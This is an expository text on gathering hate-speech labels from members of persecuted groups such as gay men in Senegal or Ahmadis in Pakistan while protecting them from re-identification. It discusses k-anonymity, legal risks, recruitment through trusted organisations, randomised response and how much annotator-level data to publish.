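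Since the rating model accepts a description in ordinary words, a user could describe the reader as an Ahmadi in Pakistan and receive a rating between 0 and 4, even if no Ahmadi's ratings were in the training data. The number would look the same as any other, so the user might not notice the gap. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details did not help with new individuals, even when people with similar profiles were in the training data. Such details should be even less likely to help with a group that is absent from the data.

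The model that Suvarna and colleagues trained on group members' labels also improved on ToxiGen posts about groups it had not been trained on, with an F1 score of 74.2 compared with 70.1 for the original model. But ToxiGen's annotators were not matched to the target group, so the improvement shows that the model's labels better match those of general annotators. It does not show whether they match the judgments of the groups' own members.

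Broad categories can also hide the absence of the targeted group. Someone building a dataset in Pakistan with the design of *ModelCitizens* might recruit three Muslims to rate posts about Muslims. If a post said that Ahmadis are not real Muslims, all three raters could agree with it. The category has to be as narrow as the group under attack, which leaves fewer eligible raters in the pool and makes it more dangerous for them to disclose their membership.

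Using a language model to simulate annotators is most tempting here, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that it may sometimes be justified where taking part would harm real people. They also point out that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, so some groups have written little of the text used to train models. If a group cannot write openly about itself, much of the training text about it may come from its persecutors.

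Builders need some real answers from members of the targeted group to check whether a simulation is right, but a modest number can be enough. If members labelled 200 randomly chosen posts, a builder could estimate, to within about seven percentage points, how often a model agrees with them. Getting even those labels requires finding members who can provide them safely.

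## Judging the danger to annotators who name their group

A builder who wants labels from members of a persecuted group has to know which annotators are members, and others could find out the same way. Before asking anyone, the builder should work out who else might find out, how, and what they could do with the information.

*Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), a paper on the ethics of crowdsourcing in language research, treats this danger as separate from the distress of reading hateful posts. The two risks need different remedies, because a content warning or a shorter shift may make slurs easier to bear but does not hide an annotator's identity.

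### List the records and who could see them

Suppose a German university wants 12 gay men in Senegal, where gay sex is a crime, to label posts about gay people. The project would create screening answers, messages, payments and labels, and people outside the project could find out about any of these.

| Who might find out | How | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| The state | A legal demand to a payment company or local partner, a phone search, a leak | Arrest, prosecution |
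| The recruiting platform | Screening answers, payment records | A closed account, or records passed to others |
| An employer | Messages on a work computer | Dismissal |
| Family | A shared phone, an unexplained payment | Violence, eviction |
| Fellow annotators | A training session or group chat | Gossip, blackmail |
| Harassers | Published data, a searchable worker number | Threats, public exposure |

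Screening questions create a record even of people who never label a post. If 40 gay men apply and the university hires 12, the other 28 have disclosed their orientation without getting the work, and their answers may stay on the recruiting company's server. Some platforms hold personal details before a project starts. According to *Beyond Fair Pay*, Mechanical Turk let researchers select workers by age, gender, marital status or political affiliation.

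A Mechanical Turk worker ID can be used to identify the person behind it. Each worker has a fixed 14-character ID, tied to an account with their full name, email address and bank details. Amazon used the same ID elsewhere on its sites, so a web search for it could turn up product reviews that identify the worker. Researchers have nevertheless printed these IDs in a published figure. In a survey reported in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), 51.3% of workers knew about the IDs but had not changed their behaviour because of them.

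Labels are a weaker clue to an annotator's group. *Beyond Fair Pay* notes that a person's judgements about hate speech can indicate their politics, but members of a group disagree so much that labels alone would rarely show who belongs to it. Written comments are more dangerous, because an annotator who explains a label with "people shout this at me" reveals his group even if he never answered a question about it.

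### Match answers to a person

Deleting names and worker numbers may not prevent re-identification, which is working out who a person is from data without names. Somebody who knows an annotator may recognise them from their remaining answers.

The ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected had no worker numbers, so Fleisig and colleagues instead numbered each distinct combination of answers about an annotator's background and online life. Fewer than 9% of the combinations belonged to more than one annotator, so the answers showed which ratings came from the same person almost as well as worker numbers would have.

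The share of annotators with a unique combination is lower than 91%, because every shared combination covers at least two people. If the 9% of combinations that were shared had two people each, about 83% of annotators would have a unique one. If they had five each, about 67% would.

A rater whose combination of answers is unique in the data can still be hard to identify. Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 raters, about one for every 15,000 American adults, so the same combination would probably also fit many people who never took part, and a stranger could not tell which of them was the rater. But a sister who knows that a woman took part can ignore everyone outside the data. She probably also knows the woman's age, education, politics, religion and whether she has children. If only one row fits, she can read the woman's answer about sexual orientation. Her task is harder than the 9% figure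 suggests, because she would not know every other survey answer and can't use sexual orientation to narrow the search.

A standard measure of this risk is k-anonymity. To calculate it, sort the annotators into groups that gave the same answers to every question an outsider might know the answer to. Then k is the size of the smallest group:

k = min(n₁, n₂, …, n_g)

Here n₁ is the number of people in the first group, and g is the number of groups. If k is 5, an outsider who knows all those answers about an annotator still finds at least five matching rows, so a random guess among them has at most a one in five chance of being right. For an outsider who knew all the answers in Kumar and colleagues' data, k would be 1.

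Asking fewer questions makes the groups larger. With the three questions in Fleisig and colleagues' short version (race, opinion of toxic posts and social media use), the groups had 31 annotators on average. But the standard deviation was 142, so their sizes varied enormously. An invented example has almost exactly the same average and standard deviation:

| Number of groups | People in each group | Total people |
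|---|---|---|
| 4 | 725 | 2,900 |
| 96 | 2 | 192 |

About 94% of these people are in a very large group, but the smallest groups have only two people (k = 2). The people in these pairs gave unusual answers, and members of a small minority are more likely than others to be among them. A dataset builder should therefore report the size of the smallest group, and of the smallest group that contains members of the persecuted group, instead of the average size. Fleisig and colleagues report neither figure.

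Replacing worker numbers with random ones does not change k. The documentation of *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgements about faces, calls the data de-identified because the researchers replaced the numbers this way, but the dataset still gives each annotator's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity. Its annotators agreed to publication, but a dataset builder who published the same four details about a dozen people in one Senegalese city could expose some of them.

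Even a summary table can include a group with only one member. D3CODE, the study of 21 countries by Davani and colleagues, lists 308 men, 245 women and one "other" among its 554 participants in India and Singapore. Its sub-Saharan region (Ghana and Nigeria) has two "others" among 530 participants. Participants could also decline to state their gender, so "other" does not necessarily mean non-binary, but a hostile reader may assume it does.

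### When joining the project gives the answer away

A high k does not help if everyone in the group has the same secret. Suppose 500 gay men label posts and all give the same answers about age and city. An outsider who knows that a particular man took part has only a 1 in 500 chance of picking his row, but can still tell that he is gay because every row belongs to a gay man.

Recruiting annotators from a single group exposes their membership from the start. The dataset's builder can delete the column that records membership in a mixed pool, but when every annotator is a member, the invitation, the payment and the training attendance list all disclose it. If 5% of a mixed pool are members, a person known to have taken part has a 5% chance of being one. That chance rises to 50% in a pool that is half members and close to 100% in a pool recruited for the group.

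Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, used three such pools in the United States: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments. An outside company recruited the raters and held their identities, while the researchers received the labels under pseudonyms. The raters knew that the company had used their identities to place them in pools.

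Using an outside company reduces the number of people who know which group each annotator belongs to, but someone still holds the list. American annotators can probably trust a company with it more safely than Senegalese annotators could, since Senegalese police might demand it. Goyal and colleagues also published every individual annotation, including 127,500 sets of ratings from the LGBTQ pool. Anyone who linked a person to one of those sets would learn that the person had identified as LGBTQ.

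The raters could also use a chatroom to support each other, which was sensible because the material was distressing. In a country that persecutes the group, a chatroom for one pool would let any member, including an informer who had lied to get in, collect the others' usernames.

### How researchers have responded

Davani and colleagues capped men and women at 60% each of a region's participants but set no quota for non-binary people, because recording this identity is unsafe for annotators in many countries. A quota would have required recruiters to look for non-binary people in Egypt, Qatar and Nigeria. Participants could still choose "non-binary / third gender" or describe their gender in their own words, so the decision reduced the pressure to disclose, but the study still recorded these answers. Of the 4,309 participants, 41 were in neither the "men" nor the "women" column.

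The researchers did not ask about sexual orientation, which they considered highly sensitive, so nobody can use the data to find out how gay participants in Ghana or Egypt rated comments about gay people. They also did not analyse caste, because they wanted categories that people recognise across countries.

In *CrowdWorkSheets*, a set of questions for documenting annotation projects, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) warn that publishing annotators' backgrounds can accidentally make them identifiable. They recommend telling people before they accept the work how the builder will store their data and whether it may become public. They also ask whether annotators can later withdraw their data. Withdrawal is worth offering, but the builder cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded.

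A trained model can also hold a record of each annotator's views. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built models that predict separately how each annotator would label a post. One of their datasets, on hate speech, had only 18 annotators. They caution that a small pool threatens anonymity when a model learns individual views, and recommend releasing individual labels only in anonymised form and with consent. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) extended this kind of model to 5,002 annotators. It notes that a larger pool can reduce the risk, but only if the predictions are effectively combined afterwards. It also notes that researchers sometimes don't need to know more about annotators, and that knowing more might violate their privacy. A dataset builder who needs to know only whether someone belongs to the group has no reason to ask about age, education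 and politics as well, and each extra answer makes the person easier to recognise.

Annotators can protect themselves by lying. Of the Mechanical Turk workers Huang and colleagues surveyed, 79.6% said they would answer untruthfully if a question felt like a violation of their privacy, and 17.1% if they feared that someone would use the answer against them. The second figure would presumably be much higher among people who could go to prison for a truthful answer.

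False answers can protect group members who hide, but they can also ruin the data. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about a group that makes up 1% of them. If half of the ten members hide, and 2% of the other 990 people tick the box carelessly or to get the work, the dataset builder has about 25 "members", of whom about 20 do not belong to the group. Careless answers are common enough to make this a concern, as Huang and colleagues discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete. The 20 people may also be in danger, because they are now recorded as members of a persecuted group.

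Some people have no safe answer when a form asks their religion. Pakistan's penal code forbids Ahmadis to call their faith Islam, so an Ahmadi who ticks "Muslim" could be committing an offence, but ticking "Ahmadi" identifies him as a member of a persecuted group.

### What the law allows

A builder should check the law in the annotator's country shortly before recruiting, because it can change quickly. ILGA World's *Pride Month*, a June 2026 update from a worldwide federation of LGBTI organisations, counts 65 UN member states, about a third of the total, that criminalise consensual same-sex acts. The number rose in 2025 for the first time in nearly ten years. Burkina Faso adopted its first such law. Senegal made its existing law harsher, and arrests and violence followed across the country.

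The count may already be out of date because it rests on maps from May 2026. Stewart's *Niger adopts anti-LGBTQ law, threatens up to 20 years in prison* (2026) reported a new law in Niger on June 12. Africanews' *New wave of anti-LGBTQ laws sweeps Africa* (2026) describes several West African countries that had outlawed same-sex relations within a few months. Ghana's parliament passed a bill against LGBTQ people, but the Speaker wants parliament to correct it before it becomes law, as Stewart's *Haste left Ghana with flawed anti-LGBTQ+ bill, Speaker admits* (2026) reported in late October.

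Laws can also become harsher after the labelling is finished. In 2024, a man in Burkina Faso could tell a researcher that he was gay without confessing to a crime. The law has since changed, but his answer may still be on a server, and he cannot take it back. The assessment therefore has to cover as long as the data or any copy of it will exist.

A country can be dangerous for annotators even if it does not criminalise same-sex acts. Russia does not, but the state has declared the LGBTI movement an extremist organisation, and ILGA World reports dozens of resulting raids on clubs and charges of "extremism" against members of the community. A Russian annotator of any orientation could face trouble for taking part in a project about homophobia.

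Data protection law offers some help. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The German university would have to follow this rule for its Senegalese annotators too. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the article also covers data that reveal sexual orientation indirectly, such as the name of an official's partner. By the same reasoning, a payment list for a pool of gay annotators would be sensitive data even without a column for sexual orientation.

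But these laws bind the organisations that hold data more than the governments that want it. Kenya, which punishes gay sex with prison, classes sexual orientation as sensitive data under its Data Protection Act of 2019. However, the Act exempts disclosures required by another law or a court order. A promise of confidentiality made in Germany would not stop a Senegalese court from ordering a local payment company to hand over its records.

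In the United States, federal rules require ethics review for most government-funded research on people, but they do not cover research inside companies, which build many of these datasets. *Beyond Fair Pay* argues that keeping a worker number is enough to require at least an initial review.

### What has happened to other records

Fleisig and colleagues, Díaz and colleagues and *Beyond Fair Pay* all warn that annotators could be exposed, but none documents a case of an annotator being arrested, attacked or outed because of labelling work. The danger is therefore an inference from the law and from what has happened to other records. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence of safety, because few projects have openly recruited persecuted people in the countries that persecute them, and a victim would have good reason not to publicise the harm.

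Identity records of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority who fled mass killings in Myanmar, have reached Myanmar's hostile government. From 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered refugees in Bangladesh and gave them the identity cards they needed to receive aid. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names to Myanmar, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. UNHCR confirmed that data in the lists submitted from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration, though it did not draw up the lists itself.

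Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 believed that the registration was only for aid and a population count. The other man was asked whether Myanmar could have his data and felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. Another refugee found a box ticked "yes" on his receipt, although nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Later, 21 of them learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all 21 went into hiding in other camps.

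UNHCR denied wrongdoing, saying that staff had explained the purposes, obtained consent and put nobody at risk. By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced any refugees from the camps back to Myanmar. The 24 interviews also can't show how often staff failed to ask for consent among hundreds of thousands of people. The documented harm is that people lived in hiding out of fear.

The case shows that a partner with a legitimate reason to hold the data can pass it to the persecutor. It does not show how likely a leak from an annotation project would be, because such a project would normally hold far fewer records, often without names or fingerprints. The case also shows that a ticked box may be weak evidence of consent. An annotator who badly needs the wages may feel as unable to refuse a question as the man who needed the card, especially if the consent form is in a foreign language.

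### Decide whether to ask

Once the list of records is complete, the builder can ask who could use each route to exposure, whether the project can close it, and what the worst plausible result would be if it stayed open. A single risk score would be misleading, because nobody has measured how often such leaks happen and because the annotators' risks are linked. If each of the 12 men in Senegal had an independent 1% chance of exposure, there would be an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) that at least one was exposed. Exposure would be less likely if the only danger were a 1% chance of the payment list leaking, but a leak would expose all 12 at once.

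The men's consent is not enough on its own to justify the risk. They may know better than the university how their neighbours and the local police behave, so the university should seek advice from people in their position before it designs the project. But the men cannot judge the security of a server in Germany or consent for the partners and friends whose names the police would find on their phones.

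The Senegalese project should not go ahead as described. The payment company would hold a list of the men, a court could demand it, and the men could be imprisoned. The university would first have to find a way to collect the labels without creating that list. If it can't, it should do without those labels and state in the dataset's documentation that no gay Senegalese labelled the posts.

Asking annotators about their LGBT status can be acceptable elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues asked a mixed pool of 17,280 Americans. Taking part revealed nothing about anyone's orientation, and the law did not punish people for their answers. The main remaining danger was that a relative or acquaintance might recognise someone's answers, and dataset builders can reduce this risk by publishing fewer details about each person.

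## Collecting judgements from a persecuted group without exposing its members

The table shows six options for the German university that wants gay men in Senegal to label posts, besides recruiting 12 of them or giving up. Each option keeps some people safer, usually by leaving somebody out of the data.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | Who goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask about membership | There is no answer to leak | Nobody can pick out the members' labels | Unknown |
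| Ask fewer questions | Annotators are harder to recognise | Less analysis is possible | Members who fear the questions that remain |
| Recruit through a trusted organisation | The builder never learns the names | The organisation takes on the risk | People it doesn't reach, often poor or rural |
| Ask members abroad | The police at home can't easily reach them | Their knowledge may be out of date | Everyone still in the country |
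| Collect guidelines instead of labels | No label leads back to a member | Outsiders may misapply the guidelines | Members whom nobody consults |
| Mask answers with chance | Anyone can deny a recorded answer | The project needs far more annotators | People who don't trust the method |

### Asking nothing, or asking less

Most dataset builders already don't ask annotators about group membership, whether or not for safety reasons. Only six of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed mention annotators' sexual orientation. Without this information, users of the data cannot tell whether members of the group under attack helped label it. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) examines a dataset whose creators did ask about religion, so users can see that Muslims made up 0.7% of the annotators (56 people) but 38.3% of the religious targets. If five people drawn at random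 from that pool labelled each post, about 3% of posts would have a Muslim annotator.

Even when annotators can decline to say whether they belong to a persecuted group, declining can suggest that they do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators are members, and half of them choose "prefer not to say", along with 5% of everyone else. Of the 95 people who decline, 50 are members, so someone who declines has a 53% chance of being one. A dataset builder can avoid this by storing "no" and "prefer not to say" as the same value. This hides the 50 members who declined among 950 people, but leaves the 50 who answered "yes" as exposed as before.

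For GENDIS, the collection of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, Koch and colleagues made the whole background questionnaire optional. Eight of the nine annotators completed it, and the researchers reported the ninth person's characteristics from their own knowledge. This undermined the purpose of making the questionnaire optional, and it would have been better to leave that person out of the totals.

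Koch and colleagues also reported characteristics by country team and omitted the more sensitive ones, but in teams of three, readers can still infer a lot about individuals from totals. *IndiBias* (2024), a test of social bias in language models, describes a three-person Indian panel as one Muslim and two Hindus. That is probably harmless if everyone involved already knew the members' religions. But if a paper reported that two of three annotators were gay, the annotator who wasn't could work out that both colleagues were.

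Even totals for a large population can reveal information about individuals. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) tried to infer individuals' characteristics from a limited number of published statistics based on U.S. census data. Their attack reached a true positive rate of 14% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Dataset builders should therefore publish few totals, and none on traits that members of a small panel keep secret.

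A builder can also ask about experience instead of identity. *CrowdWorkSheets*, by Díaz and colleagues, gives an invented example of a builder who selects people with direct experience of online harassment. The definition covers moderators as well as people who have seen threats against an identity they share, so a "yes" doesn't reveal which group someone belongs to. In Senegal, a similar question might also attract people who write homophobic posts and so have often seen them. The builder in the example screens out anyone who fails to recognise several plainly toxic tweets as toxic, which would remove some of these people.

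Asking each member to label fewer posts leaves fewer records that could expose them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found no significant link between how much training data an annotator provided and how well the models predicted that annotator's labels. However, the models did worse for annotators who disagreed with the others, and members of a targeted group may be among them. Spreading the same number of labels over more members would also put more people at risk, so reducing each member's share helps only if the project can manage with fewer labels in total.

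### Recruiting through a trusted organisation

The university could ask a Senegalese health charity to pass on its invitation. If the charity already knows which of its clients are gay, those men would not have to tell anyone new. The charity could return the labels without names and pay the men along with its other expenses. It should not draw up a separate list of participants, since the police could seize it, and the dataset's documentation should not name the charity.

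Recruiting annotators from activist circles can produce a panel that a random pool almost never would. For *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) wanted tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English labelled for gendered abuse, to train a browser tool that hides such posts from its user. Twenty activists and researchers started the work and sixteen finished it. All sixteen placed themselves on the LGBTQIA+ spectrum, at least a third were Muslim or Dalit (from the castes that others once treated as untouchable), and some were trans.

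Most of the sixteen annotators came from cities such as Delhi, Bangalore, Pune and Chennai, and all of them were active in gender and sexual rights work. A Dalit trans woman in a village who shared a phone with her family would have been much less likely to take part. They could work on a phone, but Arora and colleagues report that annotators' access to devices and familiarity with online tools still varied.

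A project in Myanmar illustrates that local knowledge and membership of the targeted group are different qualifications. For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) worked remotely with eight residents of Myanmar before the country's 2020 election. Their local partners advertised on public Facebook pages about politics and society, and a project manager in the country interviewed the first 12 people who replied. The researchers paid the eight they chose and gave each a laptop and an internet connection. This support makes it easier for poor people to take part, but someone hiding the work from their family would have to explain the laptop.

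Three of the residents improved the dataset by checking 128 Burmese search terms from Hatebase and removing 56 that would have brought in too many harmless posts. Legal experts in Yangon then asked for the guidelines to list every protected characteristic and to distinguish clearly between attacks on politicians' identities and attacks on their decisions. The team labelled 5,646 posts and found that 225 were hateful.

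Nkemelu and colleagues give the gender, language and residence of the eight people who labelled the political posts, but not their ethnicity or religion. This helps to protect them, but it also means readers cannot check whether a persecuted minority took part. The Rohingya were probably absent, since all eight were native Burmese speakers living in Myanmar, while the Rohingya have their own language and most had fled the country. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, the year after the labelling, and a list of the labellers would then have been much more dangerous.

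Both projects trained annotators in pairs who discussed their disagreements, which would expose hidden members of a persecuted group to each other. In Myanmar, agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93% over four rounds, but the average share of posts that annotators labelled hateful fell from 36% to 5%, which made agreement by chance more likely. Calculated from the annotators' totals, chance agreement was roughly 59% in the first round and 90% in the last, so agreement corrected for chance rose only from about 0.24 to 0.31. A project might therefore lose little by replacing these discussions with written reasons passed on by a coordinator.

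Any organisation reaches only part of a group, and the resulting error depends on how many people it misses and how different they are:

error = share of the group that is missing × (average among those reached − average among those missing)

Suppose an organisation reaches 20% of a country's gay men. Of the men it reaches, 90% consider a certain joke hateful, compared with 60% of the rest. The figure for all gay men is 66%, so a panel recruited through the organisation would overstate it by 24 percentage points. Recruiting more men through the same organisation would not reduce the error.

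It's hard to predict the direction of the error. Activists may be quicker to object to a joke, while men in hiding may take a threat to expose somebody more seriously. Díaz and colleagues cite research suggesting that digital crowds in poorer countries over-represent educated young men from the elite. Choosing people for their interest in a subject doesn't remove such imbalances. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of comments about celebrities in public controversies, used 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers as annotators and acknowledges that the pool was unbalanced. A dataset builder could recruit through two organisations with different members, such as a clinic and a student group, and compare their labels.

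Díaz and colleagues also warn of "predatory inclusion", in which a project brings in a marginalised group mainly to extract something from it. A platform might get a better filter while the annotators bear the risk. An organisation can bargain for its members in ways individuals can't, for example by asking for free use of the filter on its own pages.

### Giving annotators credit

The Uli paper names all but one of its sixteen annotators as authors. Authorship publicly recognises work that researchers often treat as interchangeable labour, and it can help annotators find a job or a grant. It may add little danger for an activist who already speaks publicly about being queer.

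The author list also became a partial record of who belonged to the group because, according to the paper, every annotator was on the LGBTQIA+ spectrum. The list doesn't distinguish annotators from the other project members among the 25 authors, which makes annotators harder for strangers to identify but hardly protects them from colleagues. The annotator who asked for anonymity also depends on the discretion of the fifteen others, who presumably know who took part.

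Dataset builders should make anonymity the default and ask each person privately about credit, after explaining what the paper will say about the annotators as a group. If they ask in a meeting, someone may feel unable to refuse after everyone else has agreed to be named. An organisation can also accept credit on its members' behalf, or the builders can give annotators private reference letters that describe the work without mentioning the group. Both are easier to withdraw than authorship, which stays on every downloaded copy of a paper.

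### Asking members abroad

A gay Senegalese man in Paris can label posts without risking arrest there, but he may still have reason to worry about relatives at home or about his own next visit. Crossing a border also doesn't always put people out of reach. Records of Rohingya refugees, for example, went from Bangladesh to Myanmar, the country they had fled.

People who left years ago may not know the latest insults. Nkemelu and colleagues combined the 72 remaining terms from Hatebase with 88 that a Myanmar technology organisation had collected while tracking hate speech about Covid-19. Only two terms appeared in both lists, and another five partly overlapped. The lists came from different sources, so time doesn't explain all of the difference, but the researchers observed that new hateful terms appeared quickly as public debate moved on.

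Emigrants also differ from the people who stayed. Those who left on student visas may be richer and better educated, while refugees may have suffered more violence. Either difference could change how serious a threat seems to them. Uli's panel included a Sri Lankan and some people who had lived in or moved to other countries, but Arora and colleagues don't compare their labels with those of the annotators in India.

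Dataset builders can at least test whether group members living abroad understand recent insults used in the country. If they understand only 30 of 50, people in the country who don't belong to the group can explain the other 20 in writing. The members abroad can then use these explanations when judging how offensive the posts are. This fills gaps in their knowledge but can't show what members who stayed in the country think.

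### Collecting guidelines instead of labels

Members can also explain what they consider hateful and why, and leave the labelling to others. The dataset's builder then needs fewer members, and no published label can be traced to any of them.

Uli's creators began by interviewing more than thirty activists and researchers in South Asia, or meeting them in focus groups, between July and October 2021. Participants stressed that the meaning of a post depends on who wrote it, whom it addresses and what is happening at the time. The team spent three months turning their comments into guidelines, then tested the guidelines with the annotators. The annotators disagreed because the tweets came without context and each of them imagined a different context. They considered any hate speech aimed at a woman or a queer person to be gendered abuse, even if its words had nothing to do with gender.

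Arora and colleagues therefore asked annotators two questions instead of one. The first was whether a post was gendered abuse when directed at a person of a marginalised gender or sexuality, and the second was whether it was gendered abuse when it was not directed at such a person. At least one annotator answered the two questions differently for 6,058 of the 23,266 posts (26%). The group's own understanding of abuse can thus change a large share of the labels, even if it only affects how a question is worded.

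In Uli, members of the group also applied the guidelines, so the project doesn't show how well outsiders would have done. Two other studies offer some encouraging evidence. British annotators tested by Röttger and colleagues agreed much more when they had detailed guidelines, and training on non-members' labels produced most of the improvement in an American experiment by Suvarna and colleagues. Neither study tested outsiders in a country where most people despise the group. In such a country, a dataset builder should screen annotators for prejudice and have a few members of the group who live abroad check a sample of the labels.

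Guidelines also reflect the purpose they were written for. The activists Arora and colleagues consulted didn't mind if the tool hid too much, because it only changed what its user saw. A platform that deletes posts for everyone would have to consult the activists again.

The people who help write the guidelines need protection too. In a focus group, every participant sees who else came, and a video call can leave a recording. Holding separate conversations through an organisation members trust is slower, but the dataset builder never has to learn their names.

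### Masking answers with chance

Randomised response is a survey method from the 1960s that hides each respondent's true answer but still allows an estimate for all respondents combined. Each annotator flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully whether they belong to the group. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, regardless of the truth. The dataset builder sees only the final answer.

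Half of the annotators answer at random and half of those say "yes", which adds 25 percentage points to the share of "yes" answers:

share who say yes = ½ × members' share + ¼

If 30% say "yes", the members' share is 2 × (0.30 − 0.25), or 10%. In a pool of 1,000 people, the expected answers are:

| Answer | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| No | 25 | 675 | 700 |

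Of the 300 people who say "yes", 75 are members, so a "yes" means only a 25% chance of membership.

Differential privacy is a standard way to measure this kind of protection. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Applied to a single answer, the condition is:

P(answer if a member) ≤ e^ε × P(answer if not a member)

The same must hold when the two sides are swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Here a member says "yes" with probability 0.75 and a non-member with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. According to *Crowd-ML* (2015), a paper on a system for learning from data on people's phones, the limit on privacy loss holds whatever an adversary already knows.

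The limit applies only to how much an answer changes the adversary's estimate, so the final probability also depends on what the adversary already suspected. A "yes" triples the odds of membership. For somebody picked at random from the pool, the probability rises from 10% to 25% (odds of 1:9 to 1:3). If an informer already considers a man 50% likely to be gay, a "yes" raises this to 75%. Asking again with new coin flips also weakens the protection. Three "yes" answers from the same person would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability from 10% to 75%, so the builder should ask only once.

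The masking also hides much of the information the builder wants. Suppose members rate a kind of post 3 on average and non-members rate it 2, a true gap of one point. The people who said "yes" are 25% members, so their average is 2.25. Those who said "no" are 3.6% members (25 of 700), so their average is 2.04, and the measured gap is only about 0.21. The builder can divide by 0.214 to recover the true gap, but this also magnifies random error, so the project would need about nine times as many annotators to match the precision of a direct question.

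Randomised response can help to find out whether members rate homophobic posts more severely on average, but it can't produce the members' label for each post, because that would take too many annotators. Suppose ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point. Estimating the gap between the groups' average ratings of a single post with a standard error of half a point would take about 44 annotators if everyone honestly answered a direct question about membership, and about 415 with randomised response. Most datasets have three to five annotators per post.

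The method also requires a pool that includes people outside the group, because joining an all-gay pool would reveal that a man is gay whatever he answers. Even in a mixed pool, the police might treat a "yes" as grounds for suspicion, and 225 of the 300 people who answered "yes" would not belong to the group.

People also have to understand and trust randomised response. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested the method on 6,505 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. The workers played one of two dice games in which they could cheat to win $2, then answered a question about whether they had played honestly. In one game, the researchers recorded each roll, so they knew who had cheated. In the other, they could estimate the number of cheats because an honest player had a one in six chance of winning. Workers answered no more honestly under two common versions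 of randomised response than when asked directly.

A third version, the crosswise model, pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether your mother was born in the first three months of the year. People say only whether their two answers are the same or different. Fewer cheats escaped detection this way, but more honest people appeared to have cheated. (For a persecuted annotator there is a further problem, since a relative who knows the mother's birthday can work out the secret answer.)

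In *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about the crosswise model. In their study of 1,946 students, telling students to make a good impression distorted their answers to a direct question about behaviour in traffic but not the crosswise estimates. Students also felt that the method kept their answers more confidential. But Hoffmann and colleagues treated a higher estimate as presumably more accurate, although Höglinger and Jann had shown that false positives can also raise one.

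False positives distort estimates most for small groups. If a tenth of all annotators misunderstand the instructions and click at random, a group that makes up 1% of the pool will appear to make up about 6%. Neither experiment involved a secret that could send somebody to prison. Fear of prison might make people value the masking more or make them say "no" whatever the coin shows.

### Publishing each annotator's labels

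After collecting members' judgements, a dataset builder must decide how much to publish. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail. The last column of the table adds the danger each level poses to an annotator from a persecuted group.

| What the builder publishes | What others can study | Danger to the annotator |
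|---|---|---|
| One merged label per post | Nothing about disagreement | Very low |
| The share of annotators who chose each label | Which posts divide people | Very low |
| Each annotator's labels under a code | How individuals differ | Somebody who recognises a few labels can find the rest |
| Coded labels and annotators' backgrounds | How groups differ | The data may reveal who belongs to the group |

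Prabhakaran and colleagues urge dataset builders to publish each annotator's labels, and to add annotators' backgrounds "when viable to do so responsibly". They studied a dataset in which 1,481 people had judged whether texts were positive or negative. About a third of the annotators agreed very poorly with the majority label. Average agreement with it (Cohen's kappa) was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. This small gap would not be visible if only the majority labels had been published.

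Other researchers report that missing detail holds back their work. *Beyond Consensus* attributes slow progress on models of disagreement to a shortage of datasets that keep each annotator's labels separate and include information about the annotators. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how far annotators' group membership explains polarised labels, reports that too few suitable datasets exist. Arora and colleagues published Uli's labels separately for each annotator because people judge gendered abuse differently.

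*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels on medical data usually carries little risk, because the annotators are consenting professionals "rather than vulnerable subjects". This argument doesn't extend to annotators from a persecuted group, because they are vulnerable.

Re-identification is also getting easier. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how AI agents identified participants in a set of interviews that Anthropic had released, and concludes that such attacks now take far less time and skill. Interviews reveal much more about a person than a column of labels, so the finding applies mainly to annotators' written comments. Arora and colleagues asked annotators who skipped all the questions about a post to leave a note. Such notes help a dataset's builder improve the guidelines but should stay out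 of a public release.

Some published datasets already record whether annotators belong to a group that often faces hate. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) combines eight public datasets, including HS-Brexit, which records whether each annotator is a Muslim immigrant. The paper's method learns from coded labels and doesn't use that information. Davani and colleagues also needed only codes to model individual annotators. On seven tasks, their models did as well as or better than models trained on majority labels.

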